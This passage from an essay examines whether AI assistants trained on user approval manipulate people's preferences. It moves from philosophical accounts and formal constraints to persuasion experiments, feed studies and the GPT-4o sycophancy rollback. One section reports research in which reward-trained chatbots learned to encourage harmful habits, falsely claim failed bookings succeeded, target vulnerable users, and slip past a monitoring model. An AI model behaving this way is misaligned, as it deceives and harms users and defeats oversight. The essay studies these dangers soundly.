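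His account of autonomy fits Ruth's case less well. It requires that people be able to act for good reasons, and that those reasons cohere with their commitments and life plans. Alice's concert has little to do with anything she cares about, but Ruth's reasons for running a department fit her plans very well by the end, because the assistant changed the plans too.

Other accounts require a weaker form of intent. For Marcia Baron, it is enough to aim to get someone to do what you want while being reckless about the means. That could describe the company, which wanted Ruth to report a higher number and didn't look closely at how the assistant got her to do so.

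In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues analyse manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. An incentive to influence people isn't necessary for manipulation, since an untrained system could in principle manipulate someone by chance. But Carroll and colleagues think incentives matter most in practice, because they expect incentives to produce much of the manipulation that systems learn.

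We might test for *intent* from the outside, without deciding whether software has a mind. One way is to change the situation and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence. Suppose an assistant has been putting Ruth off her ambition by mentioning fees, and she then wins a scholarship, so fees no longer worry her. If the assistant started mentioning night shifts instead, it would seem to be planning around her ambition. If it kept mentioning fees, it might only have picked up a habit. Without a requirement of intent, a system that tried a manipulative remark once, at random, would count as a manipulator.

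They expect any definition to need *covertness*. In their view, someone who knows about the influence and agrees to it is being persuaded, and someone who knows and doesn't agree is being coerced. The nagging teenager doesn't fit this division, because his parents know what he is doing and don't like it, but he hardly coerces them. It is also unclear how much a person must know. Ruth knew she was talking to an AI system but knew nothing about its training. Researchers can't reliably find out whether a system changed people by asking them, because being asked encourages people to say yes.

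The *harm* criterion matters most for a benevolent system. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition on which an action harms someone only if she would have been better off overall without it. According to the company's predictions, the assistant left Ruth better off, so it did not harm her under this definition. If manipulation must be harmful, the assistant did not manipulate her, unless losing her ambition in this way was itself a harm. But if we drop the harm criterion and count all intentional influence as manipulation, software that orders maths exercises to help pupils learn more is also manipulative, even when the pupils have asked for it.

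### Changes a person could accept

Manipulation is hard to define, so some researchers try to describe legitimate influence instead. Franklin and colleagues use people's meta-preferences to separate permissible preference change from manipulation. They focus especially on *preference-change preferences*, which concern how a preference comes about. They think people have good reason to favour methods that aren't manipulative, are intended to serve their interests and help them towards their goals. The first condition relies on a definition of manipulation, so it can't supply one. The third clearly rules out what happened to Ruth, because her goal was to become a doctor.

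They also warn against giving meta-preferences too much authority. Someone who vaguely wishes she liked opera shouldn't have to sit through it every week when she loves jazz. Asking what people would want after calm, informed reflection doesn't avoid the issue, because using calm reflection as the test already adopts a meta-preference. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge when they are most emotional.

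A company could ask users about its influence on them. Carroll and colleagues imagine Meta asking users how much time they would want to spend on Facebook next month, taking the answers into account, and later asking whether they approve of how they have changed. Carroll and colleagues admit that a platform may not like the answers, and that it would be wrong to respect some of them.

Asking people in advance has a deeper limit. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some choices, such as having a first child, lead to experiences we can't imagine beforehand and also change what we care about, so our present preferences are a poor guide to whether we should make them. Ruth could say this about medicine and about running a department. But she could judge methods of influence without knowing what either life was like. She could have told the company on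 the first day that she didn't want an assistant to wait for her bad weeks.

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes people who set out to acquire a value they don't yet fully have. A student might take a music appreciation class because she suspects classical music has something in it that she can't hear yet. Her teacher is changing what she wants, but the project is hers and she has enlisted the teacher's help. If Ruth had told her assistant that she was losing her love of teaching and wanted it back, the same replies, with their warm interest in her classroom stories, would have been a kindness.

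The AI researcher Nora Ammann applies this thinking to AI in her essay series *The Value Change Problem* (2023). She argues that the legitimacy of a change in someone's values depends on the process that leads to it, particularly on how far people direct that process themselves. She also warns that AI systems could prevent legitimate changes. Ruth could also object if an assistant had recorded her ambitions when she was eighteen and held her to them ever since.

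### Limits on how a system may change someone

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) try to turn ideas like these into rules for a system that pursues people's well-being. They start from evidence that preferences come in layers and that all the layers change through interaction. The layers range from short-term wants, through practical goals and a person's sense of who she is, to abstract values.

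The model is close to the DR-MDP, but it separates some things the earlier model combines. At each time $t$ there is a state of the world $x_t$, the person's layered preferences $\theta_t$, and her beliefs $b_t$. The system takes an action $a_t$ within an interaction structure $m_t$, which includes how it presents information and asks for input. Designers and institutions decide $m_t$, so the model can separate the effects of a learned policy from those of an interface. A trajectory $\tau$ is the whole sequence from the start to time $T$.

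The system tries to raise $\widehat{R}^\star$, its estimate of the person's true well-being over the trajectory. Kanwal and Tran add five meta-preferences that limit how it may do so. They give formulas for four:

- **Inner coherence.** The system may not cause too much conflict between the layers of a person's preferences. With $D_{coh}$ measuring how much the layers disagree in the situation $s_t=(x_t,b_t)$, and $\gamma$ discounting distant conflict, it must keep $\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t D_{coh}(\theta_t,s_t)\le\varepsilon_{coh}$.
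- **Reflective endorsement.** The person must not be too dissatisfied with the trajectory when she looks back on it with her final preferences $\theta_T$. Her dissatisfaction $D_{refl}(\tau;\theta_T)$ must stay within a tolerance $\varepsilon_{refl}$.
- **Bounded influence.** Her preferences must not move too far from where they would have been under a baseline policy $\pi_0$. The gap at time $t$ is $\Delta_\theta(t)=d(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\theta_t],\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t])$, where $d$ is a measure of distance. The gaps must add up to no more than a budget $B$, and none may exceed $\delta_{max}$.
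- **Epistemic integrity.** Factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences must not be expected to grow. For each such belief $b^{(j)}$, with $\mathcal{E}$ measuring error, $\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}(b^{(j)}_{t+1})]\le\mathcal{E}(b^{(j)}_t)$. Moral disagreements don't count as errors.

The fifth, *empowerment under uncertainty*, has no formula. The less confident the system is about what a person wants, the more it should favour policies that preserve or expand her ability to shape her own future.

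Ruth's assistant could satisfy most of these conditions. Ruth's final preferences are consistent with one another, perhaps more so than when she was tired and still studying for the exam. She endorses the whole process that changed them. She has learned true things about fees and entrance exams, so she is probably less mistaken about the facts. And if the system assigned high confidence to its estimate, the rule about uncertainty would give it little reason to preserve her ambition.

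Bounded influence is the one that could have protected her, but its formula doesn't quite match its purpose. Suppose we measure her wish to be a doctor from 0 to 1. The assistant lowers it by 0.1 a month, from 0.9 to 0.1 over eight months, while under the baseline it would have stayed at 0.9. Kanwal and Tran describe $\delta_{max}$ as the largest shift allowed in a single step. But $\Delta_\theta(t)$ is the whole distance from the baseline, so a limit of 0.15 would stop the assistant in the second month, even though it never moves her by more than 0.1 a month. The budget has a similar problem because it adds up these gaps. They total 3.6 after eight months, and if her new preference lasts, the total grows by 0.8 every month after that. Any lasting change would eventually exhaust the budget, including one that Ruth had asked for. A limit on how much the gap widens at each step would control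 speed more directly.

A lot also depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor, so that it isn't penalised for teaching. They concede that a baseline of no intervention works badly for someone whose preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination, because leaving her alone would preserve the damage. They present the formulas as a starting point and don't fix the tolerances, the distance measures or the division into layers.

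### When the system shapes the standard

The main objection to all these proposals, as to Frankfurt's test, is that a system can change meta-preferences too. Reflective endorsement is the most vulnerable because it relies on $\theta_T$, the preferences a person has after the system has finished influencing her. Kanwal and Tran intend it to protect people from regret, but a system can also satisfy it by talking someone out of her regret.

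Asking people about their meta-preferences doesn't remove the problem. Kanwal and Tran themselves stress that the way we ask about a preference helps to form it. A more thorough assistant could also have already taught Ruth to approve of being steered.

The best reply is that meta-preferences can count even if they have been influenced. Ruth's came from her parents, teachers and bosses, and we don't disregard them for that reason. We should disregard them only where the system we are judging has shaped them, much as a court discounts a witness whom the defendant has coached. The company could therefore judge the assistant by the meta-preferences Ruth held before she started using it. She could revise them at any time, but a revision would count only if she made it away from the assistant, after someone else had explained how it was trained. Engineers could also apply bounded influence separately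 to each layer of $\theta$, with a much tighter limit on Ruth's values than on her taste in films.

This reply has drawbacks. Ruth might learn something worthwhile from the assistant about when to take advice, but under the rule it would not count until she had confirmed it elsewhere. The rule would also work badly for someone who had used such an assistant since childhood, because she would have no earlier meta-preferences to consult, and nobody could say with much confidence what she would have wanted without the assistant.

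## The view that the danger is overstated

Ruth's story depends on a tactful assistant being able to talk an adult out of a settled ambition. Sceptics doubt this would happen to many people. Ruth's mother, colleagues and finances influence her too, and most attempts to change people's minds fail, including expensive ones by professionals. If the sceptics are right, the debate about whether her new preference is really hers concerns a case that hardly ever arises.

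### Why people are hard to persuade

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier (2017), in *How Gullible Are We?*, argues that people are not easily fooled. They check a message against what they already believe, trust a speaker more if she seems competent and well-meaning, and look for flaws in her arguments. Wiblin and Harris (2024), in *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, summarise the evolutionary reasoning: communication has to benefit listeners, or they would stop listening, and other great apes, which deeply distrust one another, communicate very little. Humans are open to good arguments and reliable sources, but they give up trivial beliefs much more readily than deep ones.

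Some people who worry about AI accept much of this. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay on AI safety, grants that people probably exaggerate the effects of persuasion on social media, and that evolution should have left no easy way for an untrusted party to manipulate us. But the second point applies only to untrusted parties, and Ruth trusts her assistant. It seemed competent and kind, and what it told her was true, so its remarks would have passed all of Mercier's checks.

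Sceptics also point to earlier alarms. In 2020 the political scientists Coppock, Hill and Vavreck reported 59 randomised experiments in which political advertising had small effects regardless of the message, sender or audience. Many people then feared *microtargeting*, in which a campaign uses personal data to fit its message to each voter. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of personalising a chatbot's arguments. On average, personalisation moved people by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than one point. Misinformation may be another example. Mercier told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that he thinks it is barely a problem, although 1,400 experts, policymakers and business leaders had ranked it above war as a risk for the next two years.

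Another argument is that people often do what AI systems advise, but that this isn't worrying. Someone with a rash usually does better to follow a doctor's advice than to weigh the evidence herself. If Ruth's assistant has been right about lesson plans and money, relying on it for career advice may be sensible. Stafford adds in *Language models are persuasive* that trust can correct itself, because people will trust AI models less if the models start producing a lot of made-up facts.

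### The 2020 election experiments

The sceptics' best evidence comes from a series of experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election. Academics ran them with staff at Meta, which owns both platforms, and published the first results in July 2023. Meta could not block publication, and the lead academics had the final say on the analysis.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested whether people become more extreme when they mostly see posts from their own side. They studied 23,377 American adults who had agreed to take part. From 24 September to 23 December, Facebook lowered the ranking of content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups for about half of the participants. These users got 36.2% of their content from such sources, compared with 53.7% in the control group. On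 a typical day, that meant 92 views instead of 143.

After the election, the researchers compared the groups on eight measures they had chosen in advance. These included ideological extremity, belief in false claims, and *affective polarisation*, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one. They found no measurable effect on any of them. Seven estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 or more on all eight measures. None of their 272 comparisons within subgroups was statistically significant.

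Related experiments gave similar results. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the usual ranking on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological feed for three months. Users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023) describes a third experiment, which removed reshared posts from the feeds of about 23,000 Facebook users. These users saw far less political news, but their attitudes also stayed the same.

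Nyhan and colleagues offer explanations that support the sceptical view. Political posts made up only about 7% of what the typical user saw, and people also get information from friends, television and elsewhere. Even a large change to a feed may therefore alter only a small part of the information a person receives. Persuasion is also difficult, especially during a bitter election.

They are equally clear about the limits of a three-month experiment. Many participants had used Facebook for years, and the experiment could not measure how those years had already affected them. Showing people less from their own side may also have a weaker effect than showing them more, which the researchers did not try for ethical reasons. The experiment changed only the participants' own feeds, but *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that ranking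 may also affect attitudes by changing what people are rewarded for posting.

The economist Tom Cunningham (2023) estimates that, once we allow for such limits, the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what these experiments would detect. Twenty times 0.03 is 0.6 standard deviations, more than half the rise in American affective polarisation over 40 years. But he doubts that social media caused most of that rise. The rise began about 20 years before social media existed, cable television and talk radio also spread partisan content, and many other countries have had no similar increase.

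A later experiment on X suggests how a feed could change people without the 2020 studies detecting it. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on an overall index and were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Switching the algorithm off made no difference to people who had been using it. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was off. If Ruth's assistant worked like this, cancelling her subscription would not restore her ambition.

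In that experiment neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarisation. But in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed affective polarisation among 1,256 X users in only ten days by moving hostile partisan and antidemocratic posts up or down. The view that feed ranking has little effect on political attitudes was reasonable in 2023 but is now out of date, although the effects are still modest.

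### Conversations with AI

A feed mostly selects what other people have written, whereas a chatbot can answer a person's objections. The largest test of how much this matters is a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement before and after the conversations, which lasted nine minutes on average. Talking to GPT-4o shifted people's views 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

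The researchers also trained a reward model to predict how far each reply would move someone's opinion, and had the chatbot send the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidates. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which matched that of a much larger commercial model. Ruth's company did something similar with predictions of her satisfaction, though unlike the researchers, it did not set out to persuade people.

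The most effective strategy was to supply a lot of facts and evidence. This was 27% more persuasive than just telling the model to be persuasive, and it also worked better than storytelling and appeals to people's moral values. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points, and about 30% of the factual claims it produced were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

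Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Participants exchanged typed messages with a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included the winners of an online persuasion tournament, debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and professional charity canvassers. Large cash prizes gave them a reason to try hard. The table shows how far each group moved opinion on British policy issues, compared with a non-political chat.

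| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Coached debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations, but the coaching didn't significantly improve their results. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes and how quickly, since it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

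In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus and the canvassers raised them by 6.6%, which makes it harder to believe that participants were only moving a slider to please the researchers. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that chatbots increased the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. They found no correlation between how much a conversation changed attitudes and how much it changed behaviour, so effects on opinion are a poor guide to what people will do.

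The sceptics' claim that the effects fade has held up better. In September 2026 the researchers recontacted participants in the expert study in an unplanned follow-up. Among the 2,782 who answered about policy, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

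AI systems can now persuade better than people do, and they can change more than what people say. But most of the effect of one conversation still disappears within months, and personal data adds little. Hackenburg and colleagues also accept that it would be hard to get people to spend 14 minutes in a political argument, the median in their policy experiments, without paying them. This is a serious obstacle for a political campaign, but a much smaller one for a company whose customers already talk to its assistant most evenings.

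### How well people check what they hear

The same experiments count against the idea that people defer sensibly. If they did, inaccurate claims should persuade them less, or at least make them suspicious. In the expert study, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People were also barely more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up when a larger share of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

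Chatbots can talk people out of conspiracy theories, but they can also talk people into them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) showed this in three experiments with 2,724 Americans, reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. The result weakens the hope that AI persuasion would work better for true claims than for false ones, so Stafford's correction can't depend on people spotting errors during the conversation. It could still work if journalists or regulators exposed an unreliable model, or if the model's advice kept turning out badly. Neither would help Ruth much, because the facts she heard were correct and her life has gone well.

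Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, proposes that training assistants to be useful may also give them characteristics that get past people's usual checks. This is only a hypothesis, and people don't stop thinking when they talk to a chatbot. But relying on one may do little to improve their own judgement. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), participants judged news items with and without an AI's help over four weeks. They did much better with it, but became less accurate at judging new items alone. It is reasonable to follow such an adviser while it is right, but people who do may find it harder to tell when it is wrong.

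### From opinions to values

Most of this evidence, on both sides, is about opinions on a single issue. Someone who comes to support a policy after being given many facts may think it is a better way to get what she already wanted. Ruth stopped wanting to be a doctor, and these experiments provide little evidence about that kind of change.

In the X experiment, opinions on current issues shifted within weeks but party loyalty did not, according to the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works. The university adds that deeper identities may take much longer to change. This fits Mercier's view that deep beliefs resist change, but the study lasted only seven weeks and may have been too short to detect a slow effect.

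A few experiments come closer to measuring changes in values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate, on a nine-point scale, how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, ratings in the leniency condition fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation and were 6.8 at the follow-up. Ratings of control scenarios barely changed.

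The paper's title overstates what such a small study can show. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer the same question twice. The researchers say that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but their main control doesn't, because its ratings averaged about 5.5 to begin with and had little room to drift towards the middle. Someone can also become more forgiving of one manager without caring less about fairness.

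*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports a study of 400 participants in which conversations with an AI raised people's intellectual humility by about 0.4 standard deviations compared with a control group. The gain was the same two weeks later. Many people would welcome that change, but it suggests that AI can influence general dispositions as well as opinions on single issues. Two weeks is still a short time, and the sceptics can fairly say that the evidence for lasting change in what people value is limited.

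The evidence is thin partly because few researchers have looked at repeated contact. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of conversations held over several sessions, notes that studies of AI persuasion often measure attitudes straight after a single exposure. Ruth talked to her assistant most evenings for eight months, which matters a great deal if effects fade. Suppose every conversation shifts a person's views by the same amount, and the shift fades steadily, with 40% left after a month, roughly as in the 2025 study. The total shift would then level off at about 1.7 times the effect of a single conversation for someone who has one a month, and about 33 times for someone who has one a day. Real effects would surely build up less than this, because people get bored with an argument and their views can shift only so much. Ruth's mother and colleagues also talk to her every week, and their influence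 would build up in the same way.

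## Does training on approval produce manipulation?

In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers told the chatbot to change people's minds, but Ruth's company never gave its assistant that instruction. To test the incentive argument, we need to know what a model learns when its score depends on users' approval and nobody mentions influence. Williams and colleagues tried this with simulated users, and OpenAI and Facebook have in effect done something similar with real ones.

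### What a chatbot learned from simulated approval

The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained language model from Meta. It talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation (KTO) to make the well-rated replies more likely and the badly rated ones less likely. The updated model then held new conversations, and the cycle continued until ratings stopped rising. KTO can learn from single replies marked good or bad, which is the only feedback a thumbs-up button provides, whereas ordinary RLHF needs paired comparisons.

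The researchers generated about 128,000 opening situations in four settings:

- *Therapy.* Users described a harmful habit, such as gambling or heavy drinking, and gave high ratings to replies that supported it. The model learned to encourage them. When a pharmacist with a lottery habit asked whether she could take medication from work to sell, it called the plan clever and told her how to avoid attention.
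- *Booking.* Users asked for a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or an event ticket. The booking tool always failed, but they couldn't see the error, and they gave low ratings if the model admitted it. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to ask for more details as if nothing had happened, or to suggest that the plan was a bad idea.
- *Advice.* Users wondered whether to try something risky, such as smoking or neglecting their medication. In the simulation, people who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the dangers, and far more users went ahead.
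- *Politics.* Users revealed their opinions in the way they asked a question. The model already tended to agree with them, and it learned to agree strongly with even extreme views.

One objection to the DR-MDP analysis was that training might never try the strategies that earn high reward. KTO strengthens whatever variations the model happens to produce rather than searching for strategies, and this model almost always behaved well at the start. The harmful habits still appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Presumably a slightly indulgent reply got a slightly better rating, which made the next version slightly more indulgent on average. In the terms Krueger and colleagues use, the models pursued the incentive. The researchers got similar results with a simpler training method and with three of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which is more than three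 times the size of the Llama model.

### Two users in a hundred

Few real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging theft, so in another version of the therapy setting the researchers made only some users exploitable. The model could read notes that described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else sensible advice.

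A little arithmetic shows why a large sensible majority offers so little protection. Suppose a harmful reply raises the rating by $g$ with an exploitable user and lowers it by $l$ with anyone else, and that a share $q$ of users are exploitable. A model that can't tell users apart gains from harmful replies only if

$$qg>(1-q)l$$

With $q$ at 2%, $g$ would have to be more than 49 times as large as $l$. But a personalised model that can tell users apart gains whenever $g$ is above zero, however small $q$ is, because it doesn't have to annoy the majority.

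The researchers also tried weaker clues than the word "gullible" in a user's notes, with exploitable users making up half the population. In one version, the only difference in the notes was that exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target exploitable users faster than it had from descriptions of character, perhaps because calling someone gullible had prompted it to take extra care. In another version, nothing distinguished users at the start, and the model had to work out from their replies which ones were exploitable. It made many mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with other people. A model can therefore target vulnerable people without a concept of vulnerability, as long as something about them predicts approval.

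### Tests and safeguards

Williams and colleagues then ran the trained models through standard tests. One measures whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests one. Another measures whether it praises a poem or an argument more when the user claims to have written it. A third counts toxic completions of unfinished sentences. The scores often barely changed even when every user in training had been exploitable, and they didn't change at all when only 2% had been. The tests didn't include the kind of user who triggered the behaviour. The behaviour did carry over to other situations, since a model trained only to give advice also lied about bookings.

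One of the two safeguards the researchers tried was to mix ordinary safety examples into each round of training, up to 75% of the data. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, but it improved the models' test scores, so a developer who relied on those scores would have been falsely reassured.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and veto harmful ones before the chatbot could learn from them. This helped in several settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The researchers had told the vetoing model that users couldn't see booking errors and that hiding them was deceptive, but it still let these conversations through. In the therapy and politics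 settings, the veto removed most of the bad conversations, and the chatbot learned harmful habits from the borderline ones that were left.

This makes it hard to catch an assistant like Ruth's by reading its transcripts. A question about the weather or a remark about how many people sit an entrance exam twice is harmless in itself. It becomes suspicious only when we know why the system produced it, or see how often the system produces similar messages for people whose plans would lower its score.

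The experiment has serious limits. Its users were language models instructed to behave in certain ways, and the researchers admit that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to always fail and for risky choices to reliably turn out well. The results show that these habits can emerge, but not how often they do. The model was also small, even for 2024. Wen and colleagues reported the same year that RLHF could teach models to mislead real human evaluators about factual and coding questions, which gives the findings some support. Williams and colleagues expect evaluators to be harder to exploit than users, since a model usually knows nothing about the evaluator who will judge it.

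They also observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do terrible things occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This is some evidence that such training produces manipulation, but these platforms mostly offer companionship and may attract more vulnerable people regardless of how they train their models.

### The GPT-4o update

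The sycophantic version of GPT-4o is the best-documented case in a widely used product. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI says the update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the new thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of a user added to the effect.

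OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Users in an A/B test also liked the new version, based on a comparison of their ratings and usage with other people's. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and launched it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

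The A/B test was a poor check because it relied partly on the same signal as the training. If users' approval is a flawed guide to what is good for them, the more a model exploits that flaw, the better it will look in the test. The testers' impressions were useful because they didn't come from that signal.

Two days after the full release, OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. It began withdrawing the release the next day, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to delay a release, even when users' ratings are good.

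OpenAI's first explanation was shorter and proposed a different remedy. The company published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). In it, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is very close to the score that Ruth's assistant was trained to raise.

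By August, OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback, but did not explain the change. It said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do. It also said it tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits partly reflect usefulness, but they also increase when people come to depend on a product. In the same post, OpenAI said ChatGPT should help someone think through a question such as whether to leave her boyfriend, rather than answer it for her. Ruth's assistant would have followed this rule, since it never told her which job to take.

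OpenAI's account is good evidence that training on approval can make a real product more sycophantic. It doesn't prove that the thumbs-up data was responsible, because the company changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It also gives no sign that the model had learned to change what users wanted. The model often validated doubts and encouraged impulses that users had brought to the conversation.

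### Facebook and meaningful social interactions

Facebook changed its feed in January 2018 with an explicitly benevolent aim. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, announced that the company would focus less on helping people find relevant content and more on helping them have "meaningful social interactions". He cited research suggesting that people benefit from using social media to connect with those they care about, while passively watching videos or reading articles may do them less good. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

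Engineers still needed a number to stand for a meaningful interaction. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2021, from leaked internal documents, that the company gave a post points for the responses it drew. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without comment was worth 5, and a substantial comment was worth 30. The score also depended on how close the people involved were. In an invented example, a photograph of a new baby gets 40 likes and two substantial comments, and scores 100 points. A post sneering at immigrants gets ten angry-face reactions and five substantial comments from people denouncing it and one another, and scores 200. Counting comments was a reasonable way to find conversations, but it couldn't distinguish a warm exchange from an argument.

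According to the Journal, Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had become more negative because negative posts now did better, and one Polish party's team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative. The newspaper also reported that the company had worried about falling engagement before the change, so well-being may not have been its only motive.

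Facebook later changed the formula. In 2020 it stopped boosting civic and health posts based on how widely its model expected people to share them, though the Journal reported that Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend the change if it would reduce interactions. The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that the company had also cut the value of an angry reaction in stages, reaching zero in September 2020. Facebook denied that a ranking change had caused the world's divisions, and the formula's effects are hard to separate from everything else that happened in politics in those years. The documents are much stronger evidence of what the score rewarded than of its political effects. They also show party strategists changing their tactics in response, but nothing suggests that the strategists had come to prefer negative politics.

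### Feeds ranked by what people say they want

A feed ranked by engagement does not always show people what they say they want. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with its engagement-based algorithm than without it. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared the algorithm's choices with the latest tweets from accounts people followed, using 806 Twitter users in February 2023. The researchers collected the first ten tweets of each kind for every user, then asked the user about all of them in random order. The algorithm's choices expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Users liked the algorithm's selection very slightly better overall (0.06 standard deviations), but liked its political tweets less (0.18).

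The researchers also built a third feed from the ten tweets each user said they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, almost entirely because users had left out tweets by their political opponents and attacks on their own side. It still had about as many attacks on the other side. Users chose from only about 20 tweets, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so they may have had few civil posts from opponents to include. Even so, ranking by stated preferences would have given many users a more pleasant feed without exposing them to more of the other side.

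Other studies also find a gap between engagement and stated preferences. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose the values they wanted their feeds to reflect, and the resulting order had no correlation with the engagement order. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia had 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 design a feed for an imaginary person. The participants found the feeds they designed more satisfying than one that maximised engagement, and the news sources in them were more reliable. However, people often like what they have made themselves, and the researchers had excluded anyone whose behaviour already matched their stated preferences.

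How a system asks about people's preferences also seems to matter. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48% of participants preferred a feed based on an interview about what they wanted, while 29% preferred the baseline feed. When people stated their preferences through a structured manual method instead, they split almost evenly among the resulting feed, the baseline and no preference.

People also forget to state their preferences, or don't bother. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, built a browser extension that prompts people to reflect while they watch YouTube Shorts and adjusts the feed to match. In a tiny ten-day study of 15 people, they compared it with a version that made the same adjustments only when users asked. With the prompts, people refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times without. Videos they wanted to see made up 49.3% of their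 feeds with the prompts and 20.3% without.

Compass also suggests preferences based on what people watch. Someone who dislikes a clip after watching several about video games might get a prompt to avoid video game clips in future. She may be grateful for the suggestion, but if she accepts it, the system has partly shaped her stated preference. If engineers trained such a system to raise the share of her feed that matches her preferences, it would score better by suggesting preferences that are easy to satisfy.

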